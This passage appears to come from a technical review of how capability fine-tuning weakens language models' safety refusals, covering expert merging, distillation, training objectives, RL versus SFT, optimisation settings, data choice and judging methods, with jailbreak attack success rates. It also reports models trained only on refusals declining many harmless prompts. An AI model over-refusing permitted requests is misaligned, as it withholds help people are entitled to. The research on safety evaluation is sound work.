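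Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) did include joint training in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They extended a 7-billion-parameter model with four specialists, for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code specialists also went through mid-training, a further round of pretraining on text from their subject. The team's method, BAR, keeps each specialist's feed-forward layers as a separate "expert" and trains a small router that selects which experts process each token. It averages only the shared parts, such as attention, which make up a minority of the weights.

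| Model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 31.3 |
| Weight average, no mid-training | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 36.9 |
| Weight average, with mid-training | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| BAR | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 49.1 |
| Joint retraining, no mid-training | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 47.8 |
| Joint retraining, with mid-training | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 50.5 |

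Plain averaging did much worse than joint retraining, and it broke the model when the specialists had been through mid-training. BAR did much better. Two of BAR's specialists had mid-training, so the last row is the fairer comparison. In that row, joint retraining scored 1.4 points higher overall, and BAR scored 3.6 points higher on safety. BAR is also larger than the jointly trained model, with five feed-forward networks in each layer instead of one.

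Morrison and colleagues' figures show little damage to safety from late reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, although they suggest that separate training protects against it. That stage raised the mathematics specialist's safety score from 72.7 to 75.4 and lowered the code specialist's from 77.3 to 75.3. Training a single model on all the new data in sequence still gave a safety score of 93.1.

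A developer can add or replace one expert without retraining the rest. Adding the safety expert to a model that already had the other three raised its safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and changed its mathematics score by no more than half a point. The router still needs training on examples from every domain, so a small joint stage remains, but it uses only 5% of the supervised data.

### Safety as one specialist among several

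Some developers of open-weight models do train safety as a separate specialist. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a model with 111 billion parameters, built from six specialists for code, safety, retrieval, mathematics, multilingual use and general long-context work. The recipe alternates between separate and shared stages:

1. supervised training of one instruction-following model;
2. separate supervised training of six specialists from that model;
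3. a merge of their weights;
4. separate reinforcement learning of six new specialists from the merged model;
5. a second merge;
6. final training of the single model on human preferences, to improve its style.

Returning to a common model before the reinforcement learning should keep the specialists' weights fairly close together, which probably makes the second merge easier. Cohere gives practical reasons for the design. Each team can choose its own data and algorithm, with preference pairs for safety and checkable answers for mathematics, and the company can rebalance the merged model without retraining it. Cohere does not cite conflict between safety and capability as a reason. The recipe shows that merging a safety specialist is workable at this scale, but not that it works better than training jointly.

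Reflection AI also trained a safety specialist for Beam, but used distillation instead of merging. In distillation from specialists, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of several teachers, typically the capability teacher on capability prompts and the safety teacher on safety prompts. The teachers' weights can be far apart because distillation doesn't average them.

The student still has to fit both sets of targets with one set of weights. Its loss is a weighted sum of two matching losses, so distillation is a form of joint training with better targets. Gradient conflict can return, as can the problem of choosing how to weight the two losses. Beam became more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests in this step.

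The practice is far from universal. The developers of Tülu 3 and SafeWork-R1, for example, trained for safety and capability together.

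## What makes the conflict larger or smaller

The same training schedule can reduce safety by very different amounts. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 harmless instructions and then gave it harmful requests. The attack success rate was 18.5% after training on Alpaca and 0.2% after training on Orca. Only the data differed in that comparison, but the training objective, the optimisation settings and the way researchers measure safety also matter.

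### Six objectives on the same tasks

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives with the same LoRA set-up, learning rate and batch size. Two were SFT and DPO. The others were:

- ORPO, which adds to the SFT loss a term that favours a preferred answer over a rejected one;
- KL-regularised training, a form of output matching to the original model;
- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt;
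- inoculation prompting, which rewrites half of the training prompts to ask openly for bad behaviour, so that the model ties such behaviour to the request.

In the main runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on school mathematics (GSM8K) and attacked with five kinds of jailbreak prompt. Up to 50,000 training tokens, the training objectives hardly differed in safety. From about 200,000 tokens, the attack success rate (ASR) rose fastest with SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, inoculation prompting gave 73.5% accuracy with an ASR of 9.3%, while ORPO was barely safer, with an ASR of 8.7%, and much less accurate, at 60.0%.

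The averages over all training lengths are less clear. On GSM8K, ORPO had the lowest ASR at 6.8%, but SFT came second at 8.5% and KL-regularised training was worst at 11.5%. On the other three tasks, all six objectives fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. Including the short runs in the average could hide a difference that appears only with longer training, but it doesn't explain why the KL penalty did worse than plain SFT. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, which may have been too small to keep the model close to its starting point.

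The training data also differed somewhat between objectives. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected examples for ORPO and DPO, so models trained with those two objectives also received some safety training. This may explain ORPO's low ASR, although DPO had the same advantage and did poorly.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program grades the answers, preserves refusal better than SFT. They gave 1,418 harmful prompts to Qwen2.5 models before and after training and used a classifier to judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, pooled over their five sets of prompts.

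| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.8 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
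| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 |

On average, SFT raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 points, and reinforcement learning lowered it by about 3. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning avoids the trade-off, but the average decrease comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most prompts at the start and so had little refusal to lose. In the other four reinforcement learning runs, the rate rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points, much less than the average rise under SFT. Tülu 3's safety score also fell slightly during reinforcement learning.

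Part of the gap could come from the data. Other teams had trained the two SFT models on long worked solutions, while the reinforcement learning runs used different problems and had the models write their own answers.

The team's theory starts from the best possible result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty:

*p*\*(*r*) ∝ *p*(*r*) exp(*g*(*r*)/β)

Here *r* is a way of responding to a prompt, *p*(*r*) is its original probability, *g*(*r*) is its chance of earning the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.8. If refusing and complying earn the same reward, that probability stays at 0.8. If complying always earned a reward of 1 and refusing never did, the probability of refusal would fall to about 0.6 at β = 1, and practically to zero at β = 0.001, the value the team used for its 32B model. In this theory, therefore,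 a reward that doesn't favour compliance protects refusal, and such a small penalty adds little protection.

A reward for correct mathematics easily meets that condition. But the training data contains no harmful prompts, and the theory treats every prompt separately, so it leaves out how updates on mathematics problems affect other prompts through shared weights. Harmless training weakens refusal through this effect.

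### Staying close to the original model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a reason why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Many tasks have several acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. SFT pulls the model towards whichever answers the dataset contains, even if the model was unlikely to produce them.

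In the paper's simplest experiment, a small network sees an image of an even digit and may give any even digit as its label. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.4 on "2", 0.1 on "4" and 0.5 on odd digits. Ideally, reinforcement learning raises the probabilities of "2" and "4" in proportion, to 0.8 and 0.2. Training on a dataset that always uses the label "4" moves them to 0 and 1. Both solutions are perfectly accurate, but the KL divergence of the new predictions from the original ones is 0.69 for the first and 2.3 for the second.

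In this experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. It explained 71% in tests that trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. The team also built labels that were perfectly accurate and had the lowest possible divergence. A model trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers seems to affect forgetting more than the algorithm does. The team measured forgetting on general skills such as coding and common sense, not on refusal.

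*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) included two safety datasets among its tests for forgetting. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task, and "drop" is the average loss on the other tasks.

| Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | Reinforcement learning gain | Reinforcement learning drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
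| Following precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The gap is large, but the results don't give the safety scores separately. Some of the drop after SFT may also reflect damaged answering habits. After SFT on the arithmetic puzzles, the model's win rate in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, but after reinforcement learning it was 42.0%.

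Howard Chen and colleagues attribute the small amount of forgetting in reinforcement learning to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model generates during training. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most tests, and a simpler algorithm caused about as little forgetting. SFT also caused little forgetting when the model generated new answers before each pass through the data, but it caused a great deal when the model generated answers only once, before training began.

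This last result doesn't fit the KL explanation well. The original model's own correct answers come from nearly the same low-divergence solution that Shenfeld's team describes as ideal. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14.0 points on other tasks after training on its own correct answers to knowledge questions, even though the measured divergence was only 3.0. After training on another model's answers, it lost 11.9 points, with a divergence of 9.2. The model had written only five answers per question, so it may have memorised their wording. Across all the small-model runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so closeness to the original model is a useful guide to forgetting but doesn't fully explain it.

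In the team's simulations, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very different from anything the model already did.

### Learning rate, batch size and number of steps

Kim and colleagues argue that poor optimisation settings cause much of the damage that researchers blame on harmless data. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches before each update. They trained the runs with gentler settings for more passes over the data to make up for slower learning.

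The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions. Plain requests come from AdvBench and jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. MT-Bench scores general helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the other columns are percentages.

| Training | ASR, plain requests | ASR, jailbreaks | Score on harmless prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 16.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 | 4.46 |
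| Best settings | 4.6 | 48.9 | 74.8 | 4.89 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7 | 37.3 | 80.0 | 4.33 |

Better settings cut the attack success rate on plain requests by more than two-thirds without lowering the MT-Bench score. They had much less effect on jailbreaks. The score on harmless prompts fell by almost 6 points, so part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more readily in general. The test for plain requests was also crude, because it counted a reply as safe if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry" or "illegal". But a harm score from GPT-4o fell too, from 1.59 to 1.34 on a scale of 1 to 5.

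This fits the curvature account, in which small updates protect refusal. Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the weights and found that as the noise increased, refusal disappeared while MT-Bench scores fell only slowly. Training longer was not harmful in itself, since at a low learning rate ASR fell from 15.6% to 8.6% as the number of passes over the data grew.

Their weight-averaging method keeps a running average of the model's weights, called an exponential moving average. After each step, the new average is

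η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

The average starts at the original model, and a higher η should keep it there for longer. The attack success rate was 10.2% at η = 0.01, 2.7% at η = 0.25 and 0.0% at η = 0.4, but η = 0.4 also lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29.

These results are promising, but the reason for them is uncertain because the formula does not explain them well. The original model's share of the average after *t* steps is η to the power *t*. At η = 0.25, this is less than one in a million after ten steps, so the average soon follows the latest weights and retains almost nothing of the original. If training continued from the averaged weights instead, the formula would only make each step 25% smaller. The paper's code may use a different rule, and the paper also gives η as 0.1 in its main settings.

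When a study tries only one group of settings, a bad learning rate can look like a conflict between goals. Lee and colleagues used LLaVA's training settings, and gentler ones might have preserved more of LLaMA-2 Chat's refusals. *Objective Matters* compares objectives under identical settings, which doesn't make the comparison fair because different losses produce updates of different sizes. A fairer method is to tune each objective separately and compare the best trade-offs, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with dozens of runs per task.

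Training settings explain only part of the conflict. The best settings for Alpaca still left an attack success rate of 8.1%. When Howard Chen's team lowered the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot less but also learned the new task less well, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

### The data on both sides

Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether refusals last longer when the safety data differs from the later training data. They trained Llama-2 base models on ordinary conversations mixed with refusals, then fine-tuned each model on a harmless task. Each model's refusal examples were either the most similar to the later task, the least similar, or a random selection. They measured similarity by the cosine between the hidden states that a model without safety training produced for the examples.

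The table shows the percentage of harmful answers afterwards, for models with 5,000 safety examples.

| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, dialogue summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, dialogue summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

The least similar data gave modestly safer models in all eight comparisons on harmless tasks, by 3 to 10 points, including runs with 1,000 safety examples. Part of the gap in the 13B models probably existed before the later training, since they already averaged 16.7% harmful answers with the most similar data and 10.3% with the least similar.

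Hsiung and colleagues suggest that refusals are easier to overwrite when the safety data resembles the data for the new task. The variety of the safety examples could also explain the result. Examples chosen for their similarity to one task are probably less varied, so they may teach the model to refuse a narrower range of requests.

The amount of safety data had a larger effect. In the 7B model, the rate of harmful answers after Alpaca training fell from 56.3% with 1,000 random safety examples to 41.3% with 5,000 and 32.3% with all of the roughly 7,700 examples.

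The later training data also affects the size of the conflict, especially when the dataset is small and uniform. In one experiment, researchers grouped Alpaca questions by their hidden states and took 100 from a cluster that mostly asked for lists. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on these raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 56.3%. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples that most resembled openly harmful data raised it to only 40.7%.

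Kim's team found a different pattern with Orca, which did almost no damage even though it was more similar to a safety dataset than Alpaca or Dolly was. Similarity is unlikely to be the reason, because all the similarities were close to zero on their scale. Orca's detailed answers may be closer to what a chat model would already have written, so training on them would change the model less.

The content of the safety data affects over-refusal too. In a baseline test, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trained six models on about 700 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and no harmless prompts. Across five categories of harm, the models refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones.

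### Model size

The evidence on model size is limited and mixed. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better. In experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, further training increased harmful answers at least as much in a larger model as in a smaller one. With the full set of safety data, training on Alpaca raised harmful answers by 29 points in both the 7B and 13B models, while training on dialogue summaries raised them by 26 points in the 7B model and 44 in the 13B model.

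The results of reinforcement learning on mathematics were similarly mixed, with a rise of 2.3 points for Cho and colleagues' 7B model and 4.0 points for their 32B model. The later drop in Tülu 3's safety score was also similar in the 8B and 70B models.

The effect of model size is also hard to isolate, because larger models often start out safer and already know more of the new task, so they have less to learn. Vishnubhotla's team found that training more than doubled Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.4% to 17.1%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 90.8%, and its rate of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 7.8%. None of these comparisons includes a model with more than 70 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the largest current models.

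### How measurement changes the result

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks. They argue that researchers should choose training settings by accuracy on the new task before comparing safety. Otherwise, a method can look safe because the model learned very little.

Incoherent answers were one source of error. Llama Guard 3 often classified single-letter replies as unsafe, for example. The team detected such answers by their perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model, here GPT-2. For Qwen-3-4B, measured harmfulness rose with perplexity, so a method that only keeps a model's answers coherent could appear to make the model safer. Lee and colleagues used the same classifier on models trained partly on short answers about images, so their results would benefit from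 a similar check.

The choice of judge matters even when answers are coherent. Llama Guard classifies whether a reply is harmful, while the judge supplied with SORRY-Bench checks whether the model complied. A model can discuss a dangerous request without giving harmful help, and compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates. Between the first and fifth passes through Alpaca, Llama-3.2-1B's harmfulness rate fell while its compliance rate rose. Depending on the judge, a researcher could report that this training had made the model safer or that it had weakened its refusals.

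The choice of benchmark can also change whether training appears to make a model more or less safe. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. Both results used Llama Guard as the judge.

The size of the trade-off also depends on when training stops. In most runs by Vishnubhotla's team, harmfulness rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, while accuracy on the new task kept improving. A study that stopped after one pass would find a larger trade-off than one that trained to the best accuracy. This may explain why Vennemeyer and colleagues saw ASR climb steadily with more training. Their longest run used 800,000 tokens, which is probably less than one pass through GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. They also tested jailbreaks, whereas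 Vishnubhotla's team mostly used plain requests, so the two sets of results may not conflict.
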